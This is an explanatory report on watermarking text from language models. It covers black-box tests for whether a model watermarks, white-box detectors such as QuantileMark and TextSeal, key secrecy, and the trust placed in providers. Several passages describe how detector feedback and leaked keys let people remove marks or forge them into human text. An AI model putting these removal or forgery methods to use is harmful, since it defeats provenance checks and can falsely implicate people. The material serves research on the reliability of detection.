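Editing harms recovery of the embedded message more than detection of the watermark. After another model paraphrased 400-token texts carrying 36 bits, the best MirrorMark setting still detected 58 percent of them at a false positive rate of 1 percent, but it got only 54 percent of the bits right, barely better than guessing. In the tests of the binomial scheme, all the schemes compared almost never recovered a whole 32-bit message after a tenth of the words were deleted.

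An outsider with the key can often read all or most of an identifier from long, varied and unedited text without the model. Running the model, as QuantileMark does, can improve the reading, but detection does not require the model merely because the watermark carries an identifier.

### Finding out whether a model watermarks at all

A customer without the key can still look for side effects of a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for each of three families of watermark. The tests are designed for a customer who can choose only the prompt and see only the text of the reply, with no control over temperature or access to probabilities.

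**Green lists.** The researchers ask the model to complete a short sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence begins with a phrase such as "I bought" followed by a repeated digit, and they vary the verb and the digit. In a green-list scheme, the last few tokens determine which fruits are green, so changing the digit can change the fruit the model picks most often, and the effect is the same whatever the verb. An unmarked model may also pick some fruits more often than others, but this should not depend on the digit in the same way. With ten openings, nine digits and 100 valid replies for each combination, the test needs at least 9,000 replies. To calculate the p-value, the researchers shuffle the results 10,000 times and count how often an equally consistent pattern appears.

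**Fixed key sequences.** Some schemes take their random numbers from one long secret list, starting at a random place in it for each reply. A list of 256 numbers has 256 starting places, so the same prompt can produce at most 256 different replies. The researchers send "This is the story of" 1,000 times and count the distinct 50-token replies. An unmarked model should give 1,000, while a list of 256 numbers would give about 251. Even a list of 2,048 numbers, which has more starting places than there are queries, would give only about 790.

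**Schemes with a memory.** Other schemes preserve the model's probabilities by marking each short sequence of tokens only once and choosing normally when it recurs. The researchers ask the model to pick one of two fruits and to begin its answer with an unusual string of text. After the first reply, the string is in the scheme's memory, so further replies reflect the model's unmarked probabilities. The researchers then repeat the question, clearing the memory each time. If the two sets of 75 answers differ by more than chance would explain, the model probably uses such a scheme.

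Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models, with and without watermarks. In nearly all settings, a test's typical p-value fell below 0.05 only when the model carried the kind of watermark it was designed to detect. The green-list test missed the watermark in two of eight settings on one model, Qwen2-7B. Detection was less reliable across repeated runs in some other cases. The test detected one weak green-list watermark on Llama 2 13B in only 54 percent of runs. At OpenAI's GPT-4o prices, the green-list test would cost less than $3 and the others less than $0.30 each.

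Gloaguen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. The models could still have been marked, because the tests cover only three families of watermark and were run through the programming interface, where a mark applied only in a chat app would not appear. The results also don't describe today's models. The researchers report that their approach also works on SynthID-Text, which came out after they had finished the first version of their work, so it is relevant to the current marks in Gemini and Claude.

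A provider could try to hide its watermark from such tests. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version of Aaronson's scheme that begins marking only when the text has enough entropy, which made the watermark harder to discover but also weaker. A regulator that finds no watermark therefore can't conclude that a company has broken a promise to use one. A clear positive result, however, is good evidence that the company has kept its promise.

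Even a clear positive result is about the model and doesn't establish where a particular text came from. If a customer shows that a company's replies carry a green-list mark, a newspaper still can't tell whether an anonymous letter carries it, because the test doesn't recover the key. The test can reveal some of the mark's settings, and Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the length of a 256-number key sequence to within three and could work out how strongly a green-list scheme favours its green tokens. These details are more useful for forging or removing a mark than for tracing a text.

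### Testing a provider's detector from outside

People who can use a provider's detector but have no key can at least measure how often it is wrong. They can submit texts that people wrote before language models existed and count the false alarms. If the detector flags none of 1,000 such texts, its false positive rate on that kind of writing is probably below 0.3 percent. They can also generate replies with the provider's model, edit some, and see how many the detector still recognises.

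These measurements describe the detector's average behaviour on the day of the test. They can't confirm its answer about one disputed essay, because outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The provider could later change the threshold or the key, or give a false answer about a single text while answering honestly about the thousands that outsiders use to test the detector.

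## White-box detection under teacher forcing

White-box detection uses the model's next-token probabilities as well as the key and the text. The probabilities show how uncertain the next token was at each step, and therefore how much the key could have influenced it.

To get the probabilities for an existing text, the verifier runs the text back through the model. The model reads the first token and computes a probability for every possible second token, just as it would when generating text. The software records these probabilities and, instead of sampling a token, gives the model the second token from the text. It then records the probabilities for the third token and continues to the end. Researchers call this teacher forcing, a term from the training of language models, in which the existing text is the "teacher" and replaces whatever the model would have written. Because all the tokens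 are already known, a computer can process them together, which is much faster than generating the text.

### What the probabilities add

In the Gumbel scheme, the key gives each token in the text a number between 0 and 1, and in unmarked text every value is equally likely. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) gives a formula for how common a value r is in marked text, if the verifier knows the probability p of each token that the model could have chosen:

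f(r) = Σ r^(1/p − 1)

The sum runs over all those tokens. If f is 1, the value is equally common in marked and unmarked text, so it is not evidence either way.

Suppose the number is 0.80. After "The weather today is cold and", where the four candidate words had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, f is 1.69. If the probabilities had been 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, f would be 1.11. A detector with access to the model adds the logarithm of f for each token, so the first case counts about five times as much as the second. A detector without the model adds 1.61 in both cases. It also counts tokens that the model was certain to choose, although these contribute only noise.

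*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) explains that, even without the probabilities, a Gumbel detector can show that the numbers are not evenly spread. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) assumes that the verifier generally does not know the probabilities, and instead uses a statistical model of how they vary. QuantileMark's detector cannot work without the probabilities, because they determine where the software writes the message.

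### How QuantileMark writes a message

Each of the 12 symbols in QuantileMark's 24-bit message holds two bits and so has M = 4 possible values. At every token, the software does the following:

1. It hashes the key with the preceding tokens. The result selects one of the 12 symbols and randomly matches the four possible values to four bins.
2. It sorts the candidate tokens by probability and lays them end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability.
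3. It cuts the line into four bins of equal length.
4. It finds the bin that matches the symbol's value, picks a random point inside that bin, and outputs the token that covers the point.

Ordinary sampling is the same as picking a random point on the line. The watermark restricts the choice to the target bin, which is one quarter of the line. When r is the target bin, token v has probability M × μ(v, r), where μ(v, r) is the length of the overlap between v and r.

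Suppose four tokens, A to D, have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Token A covers the first three bins and the first fifth of the last one. The table shows how often the software outputs each token for each target bin.

| Token | Part of the line | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| B | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
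| C | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| D | 0.95 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Averaged over the four bins, A appears 80 percent of the time, as it would without a watermark. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of probabilities if each bin is equally likely to be the target.

QuantileMark is designed so that no user gets worse text because of their number. MPAC favours one of four random parts of the vocabulary, and the natural word might fall in the part for "10". A user whose number has "10" at that position would get that word, while MPAC would push other users towards unlikely ones. QuantileMark gives every value a quarter of the probability. A user whose target is bin 4 still gets an unusual word four times out of five, but the matching of values to bins changes with each token, so no number always gets bin 4.

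The matching repeats when the same preceding tokens recur, but the software can leave the next token unmarked in those cases, as StealthInk does. In a question-answering test, this reduced the share of bits recovered correctly only from 95.0 to 94.4 percent.

### How the detector reads the message

The detector uses teacher forcing to rebuild the line at every step, and the key to find which symbol the step belongs to and how values match bins. It cannot see the random point, but it knows that the point lay somewhere in the stretch covered by the token in the text. The probability that the point was in bin r is therefore the share of the token that lies in that bin:

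p(r) = μ(v, r) / p(v)

For token A, this is 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.3125 for each of the first three bins and 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625 for the last. Token B lies entirely in the last bin, so the bin is certain when the token is B.

The detector then converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which it can add up over many tokens. A probability of 0 or 1 would give infinite log-odds, so the software keeps all probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.999999.

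| Token in the text | Score for bins 1, 2 and 3 | Score for bin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.79 each | −2.71 |
| B | −13.8 each | +13.8 |

Suppose two tokens belong to the same symbol. The first is A, at a step where "10" matches bin 3. The second is B, at a step where "10" matches bin 4. The total for "10" is −0.79 + 13.8, or about 13.0. Every other value totals less than −14, so the detector decodes the symbol as "10".

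After decoding all 12 symbols, the detector averages the log-odds of the winning values over the whole text and reports a watermark if the average exceeds a threshold. On question answering, watermarked texts scored −0.05 on average and human-written ones −3.15, so a slightly negative score was strong evidence of a watermark. The right threshold depends on the model and the kind of writing, so the verifier has to set it by running the detector on unmarked texts.

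### How much one token can reveal

A token's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability one eighth has 3 bits. Zhu and colleagues prove that a token never provides more information about its bin than its surprisal, however many bins there are. This is because a likely token covers a long stretch of the line, and the point could have been anywhere in it.

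With four equally likely bins, the detector starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Token A has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and removes only 0.18 bits of that uncertainty, while token B has a surprisal of 3.3 bits and removes all 2 bits. Since A is much more common, a step of this kind removes 0.54 bits on average.

If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99, the average would fall to about 0.02 bits per token. The 25 tokens that each symbol gets on average would then yield a total of only half a bit, too little to read a two-bit symbol. Access to the model lets a verifier use the available evidence better, but the verifier still can't recover a message from text in which the model had almost no choice of tokens.

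The same limit explains why more bins don't allow a longer message. Zhu and colleagues got the best results with four or eight bins. When they used 16, the detector still recognised marked texts well but read far fewer bits correctly. With only two bins, human-written text gets a high score. Human writers often choose words to which the model assigns low probability, and each of these points to one bin with near certainty. When there are only two bins, the detector can easily find a message that happens to agree with these words.

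### How well it worked

Zhu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B continue news-like web pages from the C4 collection and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer questions that people had asked online. For each task, they compared 500 marked texts with 500 written by people, all 300 tokens long. Each marked text carried 24 bits. The table also gives their results for the text-only schemes MPAC and StealthInk. Detection rates are at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

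| Task | Measure | QuantileMark | MPAC | StealthInk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Bits right | 98.9% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| C4 | Marked texts detected | 98.4% | 98.0% | 79.2% |
| C4 | Perplexity (7.7 if unmarked) | 7.4 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | Bits right | 95.0% | 87.7% | 74.5% |
| Question answering | Marked texts detected | 100% | 80.6% | 24.3% |
| Question answering | Perplexity (2.6 if unmarked) | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

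On C4, QuantileMark produced more fluent text than MPAC but recovered only slightly more bits. Its advantage in bits recovered was much larger on question answering, where the model's word choices were more predictable. If errors were independent, QuantileMark would recover the whole user number from about 29 percent of the answers, compared with 4 percent for MPAC.

Longer numbers are harder to recover. With 32 bits in the same 300 tokens, 92 percent of the bits were right, which corresponds to recovering the entire number about 7 percent of the time. With 56 bits, 87 percent of the bits were right.

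These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from access to the model. QuantileMark inserts its mark differently from MPAC, so the two detectors were tested on different texts. The false positive rate is also a rough estimate, because one percent of 500 texts is only five. That is far too few to set a threshold for accusations that should be wrong only once in 10,000 cases.

QuantileMark's detector took about a third of a second per text. MPAC's took a tenth of a second, but StealthInk's was slower than QuantileMark's on both tasks, even though StealthInk's detector doesn't run the model. White-box detection adds little computing time for a company that already hosts the model.

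Editing reduced QuantileMark's advantage. With a fifth of the tokens in the C4 texts replaced by synonyms, QuantileMark read 97 percent of bits correctly and MPAC read 95 percent. With a tenth of the tokens deleted, QuantileMark read 87 percent and MPAC 88 percent. When another model paraphrased the texts, QuantileMark read 76 percent and MPAC 72 percent, but MPAC was slightly better at detecting that a mark was present. It scored a marked text above an unmarked one 79 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for QuantileMark and 50 percent for guessing.

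Part of the reason is that an edit changes the hash, as it does in other schemes, and also changes the text from which a white-box detector computes the model's probabilities. QuantileMark's scoring may make this worse. If an editor replaces token A with token B, the detector treats token B as near-certain evidence for bin 4, whereas MPAC would count the same edit as one vote out of 25.

### Marked text or only model text

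If people write words to which the model assigns low probability, a detector that uses the model might separate human writing from the model's writing without detecting the watermark.

Zhu and colleagues checked this by replacing the human-written texts with unmarked texts that the same model generated from the same prompts with the same settings. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector caught 99 percent of marked C4 texts and 95 percent of marked answers. The detector therefore relied mostly on the watermark. The difference between human and model text had helped a little on question answering, where the detector had caught 100 percent of marked answers when the unmarked texts were human-written.

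Zhu and colleagues set a new threshold for this comparison. In practice, a verifier might set the threshold using human-written essays and then test an unwatermarked essay from the model. More than 1 percent of such essays might exceed the threshold, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many would.

A verifier could avoid this problem by also scoring the text with thousands of random keys. Unmarked text is unrelated to the real key, whoever wrote it, so the real key should score no better than the others. If it scores higher than 9,999 random keys, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. The model has to process the text only once, because its probabilities do not depend on the key.

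*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) deliberately combines watermark detectors with detectors that look for other signs of machine writing. It does so because training a model to follow instructions can leave it with few plausible word choices, which weakens the watermark. The combinations performed better than either kind of detector alone under a wide range of conditions. A combined score is useful to a website that wants to find generated text. A court that wants to know whether a particular provider's watermark is present should ask for the watermark result separately, because a high combined score may come mostly from the writing style.

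### What the verifier has to hold

Any detector that uses the secret key also needs the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. To run QuantileMark's detector as designed, a verifier needs three more things.

**The weights.** The verifier needs the model that wrote the text, and a computer large enough to run it.

The software usually excludes very unlikely tokens and adjusts the probabilities of the rest before it chooses one. The tests used the 128 most likely tokens and a temperature of 1. A detector with different sampling settings puts the boundaries between tokens in the wrong places.

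Ideally, the detector has the prompt, because a word may be likely after one question and unlikely after another. In the question-answering tests, the detector received the answer with the chat format's standard headers, apparently without the question, and still read 95 percent of the bits correctly. The earlier sentences of an answer probably supply most of the context needed for the later ones. Detection without the prompt may be harder for a summary of a long document, because the document largely determines which words are likely.

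Zhu and colleagues tested detectors with the wrong settings. The share of bits read correctly stayed high at assumed temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2, and remained stable when the detector considered only the eight most likely tokens. A wrong temperature moves the boundaries but keeps the tokens in the same order, so most of them stay near the right bins. Some errors still occur. In the example with tokens A to D, a detector that assumes a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1 would compute probabilities of about 0.73, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.07. After token B, it would give bin 4 a probability of 82 percent instead of 100 percent. After token A, it would wrongly rule out bin 4, although the software outputs A in a fifth of the cases where bin 4 is the target.

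A different model could also change the order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that detection might work with a closely related model that uses the same tokenizer, or with a smaller model trained to imitate the original. They did not test either, so an outside verifier can't yet rely on a substitute model.

This matters most once a provider has retired the model. A text-only detector needs just the old key and tokenizer, which take up almost no space. Even these are easy to lose, and Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* warns customers who host Mistral models themselves that they must preserve their keys to recognise past marks. With QuantileMark, the provider would also have to keep the weights of every version it had released and software that can still run them. If nobody knew which version generated a text, the verifier would have to try each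 one and allow for the extra chances of a false match.

When a model's weights are public, as Llama's are, anyone can do the teacher forcing. A company that runs such a model with QuantileMark could give its key to a court, and the court could compute the probabilities without relying on the company. But public weights also let anyone run the model with ordinary sampling and produce text with no watermark.

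If the weights are secret, the provider could run the model and hand over only the results. For each token, the verifier needs the token's probability and the combined probability of the tokens ranked above it, or 600 numbers for a 300-token text. These numbers and the key are enough to decode the message. But the verifier would have to trust the numbers, and a provider that wanted to hide a watermark could alter them.

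### Weighting the evidence with a smaller model

A verifier can get some of the benefit of the probabilities without the original model. The detector for TextSeal, Meta's zero-bit Gumbel watermark, can work from the text without any model, and a model only helps to weight the tokens.

Sander and colleagues run a second, usually smaller model over the text and compute the entropy H of its probabilities at each token. The weight of the token is

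w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values in the text. The most predictable token gets a weight of 0.1 and the least predictable a weight of 1. The detector multiplies each token's usual Gumbel score by its weight and adds up the results.

TextSeal also switches randomly between two keys, so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. The detector has no record of which key TextSeal used for a given token, so it computes the score under both keys and weights each score by how often TextSeal uses that key, by default 90 percent for the first and 10 percent for the second.

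Earlier detectors used entropy more crudely. In *How good is post hoc watermarking with language model rephrasing*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues tested an auxiliary model that filters tokens by entropy. TextSeal keeps every token but gives less weight to the predictable ones.

TextSeal's results show the value of model access more clearly than QuantileMark's, because Sander and colleagues scored the same marked texts with and without a model. The texts came from Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

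| Model used for the weights | Typical p-value | GPU memory | Time for 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 63,000 | None | 3 milliseconds |
| Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, compressed | 1 in 1.6 million | 1.4 GB | 46 milliseconds |
| The original 27-billion-parameter model | 1 in 160 million | 50.1 GB | 85 milliseconds |

The small model fits on an ordinary laptop's graphics card and provides about two-fifths of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Without any model, the verifier would need roughly 1.7 times as much text to get evidence as strong as the original model gives. This may make no practical difference for a long essay, but it could determine whether the test reaches a conclusion on a short letter.

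Using the wrong model is also less risky here than with QuantileMark. The key's numbers are random for unmarked text, however the detector weights them, so a poor choice of model weakens detection but doesn't cause extra false alarms. The verifier must still choose the model before seeing the scores, because trying many models and keeping the best result would make false alarms more likely. Sander and colleagues tested the detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, using the small model for the weights, and the share it flagged never exceeded the intended false positive rate.

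The same scores can show which part of a document carries the mark. TextSeal's detector searches windows of different lengths and makes the test stricter the more windows it tries. In one experiment, Sander and colleagues inserted 400 marked tokens into longer unmarked documents. A test of the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 once documents were about 4,000 tokens long, while the window search still gave p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens. Splitting the marked passage into five pieces made the window search much less effective.

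### Mistral's TextOrca

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes another Gumbel watermark, Keyrings, and its detector, TextOrca. Keyrings secretly picks one of several sets of keys for each request, which keeps repeated answers varied. TextOrca groups tokens into bins by probability and weights each bin, so the verifier presumably needs a model that supplies at least approximate probabilities.

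For unmarked text, each token's Gumbel score follows a known distribution, so an exact formula gives the chance that a weighted total of the scores exceeds a given value. Sander and colleagues found this formula numerically unstable when the weights are close together, so they used an approximation. TextOrca reports a p-value that is never smaller than the true one, and it needs no unmarked texts for calibration. Mistral proved the method's guarantees in the proof checker Lean.

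With the false positive rate set to 0.1 percent, TextOrca detected 91 to 95 percent of 256-token responses marked with Keyrings. Detection rates were lower for SynthID-Text, textGrain and a newer version of TextSeal at a comparable loss of variety. Because these figures depend on both the watermark and the detector, Mistral also ran TextOrca on text marked with TextSeal. TextOrca detected more of the marked responses than TextSeal's own entropy-weighted detector, so better statistics can improve detection even after the provider has inserted the mark.

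A detector that doesn't depend on the exact generator is also easier to use when one company offers several models. Vibe, Mistral's assistant, marks text from other companies' models as well as its own. A QuantileMark detector would have to run each of these models in turn.

### Testing a model for training on marked text

Teacher forcing can also help a provider detect whether a competitor trained a model on the provider's output. A model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the tokens that the key favoured.

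Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write watermarked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, kept 2,352 of the solutions and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter model. They then fed the solutions to the smaller model by teacher forcing and recorded the token to which it gave the highest probability at each position. Those tokens had higher numbers under the key than expected by chance (p ≈ 10⁻⁸⁴). Giving more weight to high-entropy positions reduced the p-value to about 10⁻¹¹⁰. They scored each sequence of preceding tokens only once per solution, because otherwise the smaller model could have matched the key just by copying a phrase from earlier in the text.

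For this test, the provider needs its own key and must run the competitor's model. If the competitor has published the weights, the provider can run the model without asking. Otherwise, it needs either an interface that accepts partial text and returns the most likely next token, or an order requiring the competitor to run the test.

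## Why the detection key is kept secret, and what that asks others to trust

Text-only and white-box detectors both need the provider's key. If providers published their keys, any teacher or court could test a text without asking permission. Providers keep their keys secret because, in most schemes, the key that detects a watermark can also insert one.

### What a published key would allow

If a provider published the key to a green-list watermark, anyone could work out which words were green at each point in a text. The 200-token passage in the earlier example needed 129 green tokens to count as marked, only 29 more than a writer would produce by chance. Somebody with the key could choose enough green words to reach that number in a libellous article written without a model, and the provider's detector would report the article as marked.

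The key would be just as useful to someone hiding their use of a model. A student who rewords a generated essay has to guess how much rewording is enough. With the key, the student could run the test after each change and stop when the result was negative.

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, add that forgers could produce so much marked text that nobody would rely on the detector. A company accused of generating a harmful text could also lose the defence that the text lacks its mark, because the accuser could have added the mark. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* concludes that a scheme with a private key cannot both support independent verification and keep the secrecy that its security depends on.

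Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent every kind of forgery. Someone can take text the model watermarked and change a few words, for instance by adding a person's name to an insulting sentence. The watermark survives light editing, so the altered text still tests positive. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote any particular sentence as it stands.

### What a detector gives away

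A provider can keep the key secret and let people submit texts to its detector, but the answers still reveal something about the key. If the score rises when one word replaces another, the user learns that the key favours the new word at that point. With enough such answers, a user can do some of what the key itself would allow.

*Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for three-dimensional scenes, describes how the music industry's Secure Digital Music Initiative gave outsiders access to a watermark detector like one inside a music player. The initiative did not disclose how the detector worked, but the detector's answers were often enough to help outsiders evade it. The paper advises against relying on a public detector where security matters.

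Researchers long assumed that an open detector for text watermarks would be dangerous, but they did not measure how dangerous. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) compared attackers who had no detector with attackers who could see different amounts of its output. They tried to remove the marks from 1,000 marked answers, averaging 360 tokens, to everyday questions, and to forge marks into 1,000 answers that people had written. The table gives their results for the two-key Gumbel scheme that TextSeal uses, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

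| What the detector shows | Marks removed by rewording the text | Marks forged by changing a tenth of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no public detector | 82% | 0.1% |
| Only "marked" or "not marked" | 93% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 48% |

The yes-or-no detector gave forgers no measurable help, since the false positive rate alone would produce the 0.1 percent result. Token scores made forgery practical, and with a single-key green-list scheme, rewording guided by them forged the mark in 79 percent of texts, compared with about 1 percent with the yes-or-no detector. Milis and colleagues also found that showing one p-value for the whole text is about as risky as showing token scores, because a user can compare the p-values of two versions.

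Removal was easy at every level of access. Rewording defeated the watermark 82 percent of the time even when the attacker had no access to a detector. With yes-or-no answers from a detector, the attacker mainly learned when to stop, which left the text slightly closer to the original. Each check uses a query, so a provider can slow the attacker by limiting how many texts each person may submit. Limits also matter because somebody who submits thousands of texts will eventually find one that the detector wrongly flags.

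Some forgers can learn the watermark's pattern from a large collection of marked text, without using a detector. In tests by Milis and colleagues, this worked on most texts when the watermark's hash used two preceding tokens, but on at most 3 percent when it used three. The watermark's design may therefore matter as much as who can use the detector.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about detailed feedback in *VOW*, whose detection service lets the person checking a text learn whether each token is green. They showed that such feedback was enough to build text, without the key and outside the provider's system, that tested positive on all three green-list detectors they tried. A detector can therefore work correctly and still return a positive result for text that the provider's model did not write.

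These measurements are a good reason to withhold the key and the scores from the general public, but a much weaker reason to withhold a yes-or-no detection result. However, outsiders are least able to check a result given only as yes or no.

### A shared secret cannot convince an outsider

Cryptographers faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. Suppose a shop and a wholesaler share a secret key. The shop orders 500 chairs and attaches a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the order and the key. The wholesaler recomputes the tag. If the tags match, the wholesaler knows the shop sent the order, because nobody else has the key.

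If the shop later denies having ordered the chairs, the tag can't prove in court that it did, because the wholesaler has the key too and could have written both the order and the tag. Course notes from Rutgers University give this as one of the problems that led Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to propose digital signatures in 1976.

A digital signature uses two related keys instead of one. Fairoze and colleagues define a signature scheme by three procedures:

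- **Gen** creates a private key and a matching public key.
- **Sign** uses the private key and a message to produce a signature.
- **Verify** uses the public key, the message and the signature, and returns true or false.

The scheme is unforgeable if an attacker who has the public key and can obtain signatures on any messages they choose has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. The shop can then publish its public key and keep its private key secret, so that the wholesaler, a judge or a stranger can verify the order without being able to forge the shop's signature.

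In a scheme that Leslie Lamport described in 1979, anyone can check a signature, but only the signer can make one. To sign a single yes or no, the shop first picks two long random numbers, one for each answer, and publishes a hash of each. To sign "yes", it reveals the number for "yes". Anyone can hash that number and see that it matches the published value, but nobody can work backwards from the other hash to the number for "no".

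An ordinary watermark resembles the authentication code in that the people who can check it are the people who could have made it. Changing one character of the order invalidates its tag, however, while a watermark is a statistical pattern that tolerates some editing. In both cases, an outsider has to rely on the word of someone who holds the key. Even when a provider honestly reports that an essay is marked, the teacher has only the provider's word to show a third person.

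Giving a court the key helps, but the court also needs to know that the provider chose it before the dispute. Otherwise, the provider could try keys until one made the text appear to be marked. For any given text, about one random key in 5,000 produces a p-value of 0.0002 or less. If each test takes 3 milliseconds, as TextSeal's text-only detector does on 400 tokens, the provider would find such a key in about 15 seconds. At that speed, reaching a p-value of one in 10 billion would take about a year. A court should therefore ask for either a very small p-value or evidence that the provider committed to the key in advance, which some newer designs require.

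### The root of trust

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The entry *root of trust* in AKIT, an Estonian glossary of security terms, uses a stricter definition from the standard ISO/IEC 11889, in which a root of trust is a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

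The ISO wording fits a provider that runs the only detector for its watermark. If the provider falsely reports that a particular letter is unmarked, nobody without the key can discover this. Zhu and colleagues called the provider the root of trust for identity because it holds the user records. Keeping the key secret also makes the provider the root of trust for whether a text is watermarked.

Every verification has to trust something without checking it, so relying on such a root of trust isn't a defect in itself. The security chip in a phone often serves as one. Unlike a chip, a provider may have a great deal to gain from a wrong answer when the question is about its own product. Luan and colleagues design their system assuming that the detection service may be malicious, since it "may have an interest in the audit outcome".

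### How C2PA moves the trust elsewhere

Pictures, video and other files can carry a real digital signature. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the camera or program that makes a file records statements about it, such as which tool created it, and signs them with a private key. The signed record, called a manifest, is normally stored inside the file.

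A newspaper that receives a picture with such a record can check it without contacting the company that signed it:

1. The newspaper's software uses the signer's public key to verify the signature. If somebody has altered the signed statements, the check fails.
2. The software then has to establish whose key it is, because anyone can create a pair of keys and call themselves a famous company. A certificate supplies this information. In it, an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer.
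3. Finally, the software looks for the certificate authority on a trust list, a published list of the authorities that C2PA accepts.

C2PA (2025) allows any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's certificate policy to join the list. A separate list covers the services that time-stamp signatures. These time-stamps must be trustworthy because a signature made during a certificate's lifetime remains valid after the certificate expires. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists*, this rule applies even to an earlier, interim list that closed to new certificates on 1 January 2026.

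Readers still have to trust somebody under this system. A careless certificate authority could issue a certificate to an impostor, and C2PA decides which authorities belong on the list. Anyone who steals a company's private key can sign as that company, and a company can sign a false statement. But anyone can repeat the signature check, and others can use a signed false statement as evidence against the company, whereas a provider that gives a false answer about a watermark leaves no comparable evidence.

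Content Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the manifest, and some websites discard metadata when they process an upload, so a missing credential proves very little. Milis and colleagues note that the system doesn't work at all for plain text. A paragraph copied into an email has no metadata, so only a pattern in the words themselves can survive the copying.

A document file can contain both a signed manifest and watermarked text. Nemecek and colleagues warn that the two can contradict each other after someone edits the file. There is also no settled way to check a text that has passed through more than one provider's model.

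### What a provider could gain from a false answer

Fairoze and colleagues imagine a company in court because its model allegedly produced inappropriate text. If only the company can check for its watermark, the court must rely on a defendant that has a reason to deny the watermark is there. A false denial would be hard to recognise, because even an honestly run detector often misses watermarks in short texts.

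A provider that accuses a competitor of training on its output would benefit if the competitor's training data appeared to carry its mark. In *Position*, a paper on the incentives behind watermarking, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar fraud with watermarks in a model's weights. A dishonest owner could withhold or falsify the key and claim to have found its mark in someone else's model. They suggest that a platform that distributes models, such as Hugging Face, could act as a neutral arbiter and keep verified records of who owns which mark.

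A provider could falsely claim that a critic's article carries its watermark, much as in Räz's example of the old dissertation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a person wrongly flagged by a provider's detector can dispute the finding only with tools the provider controls. Even if the provider is honest, the person has no independent way to find a mistake.

A dishonest provider can exploit a secret key without making a false report. Liu and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A provider could use its watermark to recognise its own model's answers and vote for them.

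These cases are hypothetical, and a provider has no stake in most of the texts people would want to check. Lying about a result would also be risky, because users can check whether the detector recognises text from their saved conversations, and a regulator can test a sample of the model's output. Employees may disclose the lie, courts punish false evidence, and a provider that kept accusing its customers would lose them.

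Most of these restraints work best against a provider that lies often. An auditor with access to the keys and the detector's records would have a better chance of exposing a single false answer. Nemecek and colleagues note that audits of key management are normal in other security-critical fields, but no organisation has the accreditation or the access to carry them out for text watermarks.

### Why providers have had little reason to help

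Liu and colleagues argued in October 2025 that text watermarks had spread slowly mainly because the company that adds one gets little in return. The benefits go mostly to others, such as teachers and websites, while users who dislike the watermark can switch to a competitor that doesn't use one or run an open model on their own computer. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) likewise observes that the party paying for the watermark may not benefit from verification.

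OpenAI's history fits this account. According to *SoK* (2025), the company developed a watermark for ChatGPT but held it back, partly because feedback suggested people might use the service less. The reaction to Claude's watermark in August 2026 suggests OpenAI's fear was reasonable. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Neither the reports nor the endorsements show how many customers Anthropic lost.

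The European marking rule reduces this competitive problem, because rivals that serve Europe have to mark their output too. But providers still want to keep their customers comfortable, and a watermark that few people can test for causes those customers little trouble. Providers therefore have a commercial reason as well as a security reason to restrict detection, and outsiders can't easily tell which one is behind a particular restriction.

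Liu and colleagues look for uses in which whoever wants to check for the watermark also controls the key. A developer can watermark its model's output to keep that text out of its own future training data, which requires no public detector. An organisation can watermark summaries of its confidential documents and later trace leaks with a key it holds.

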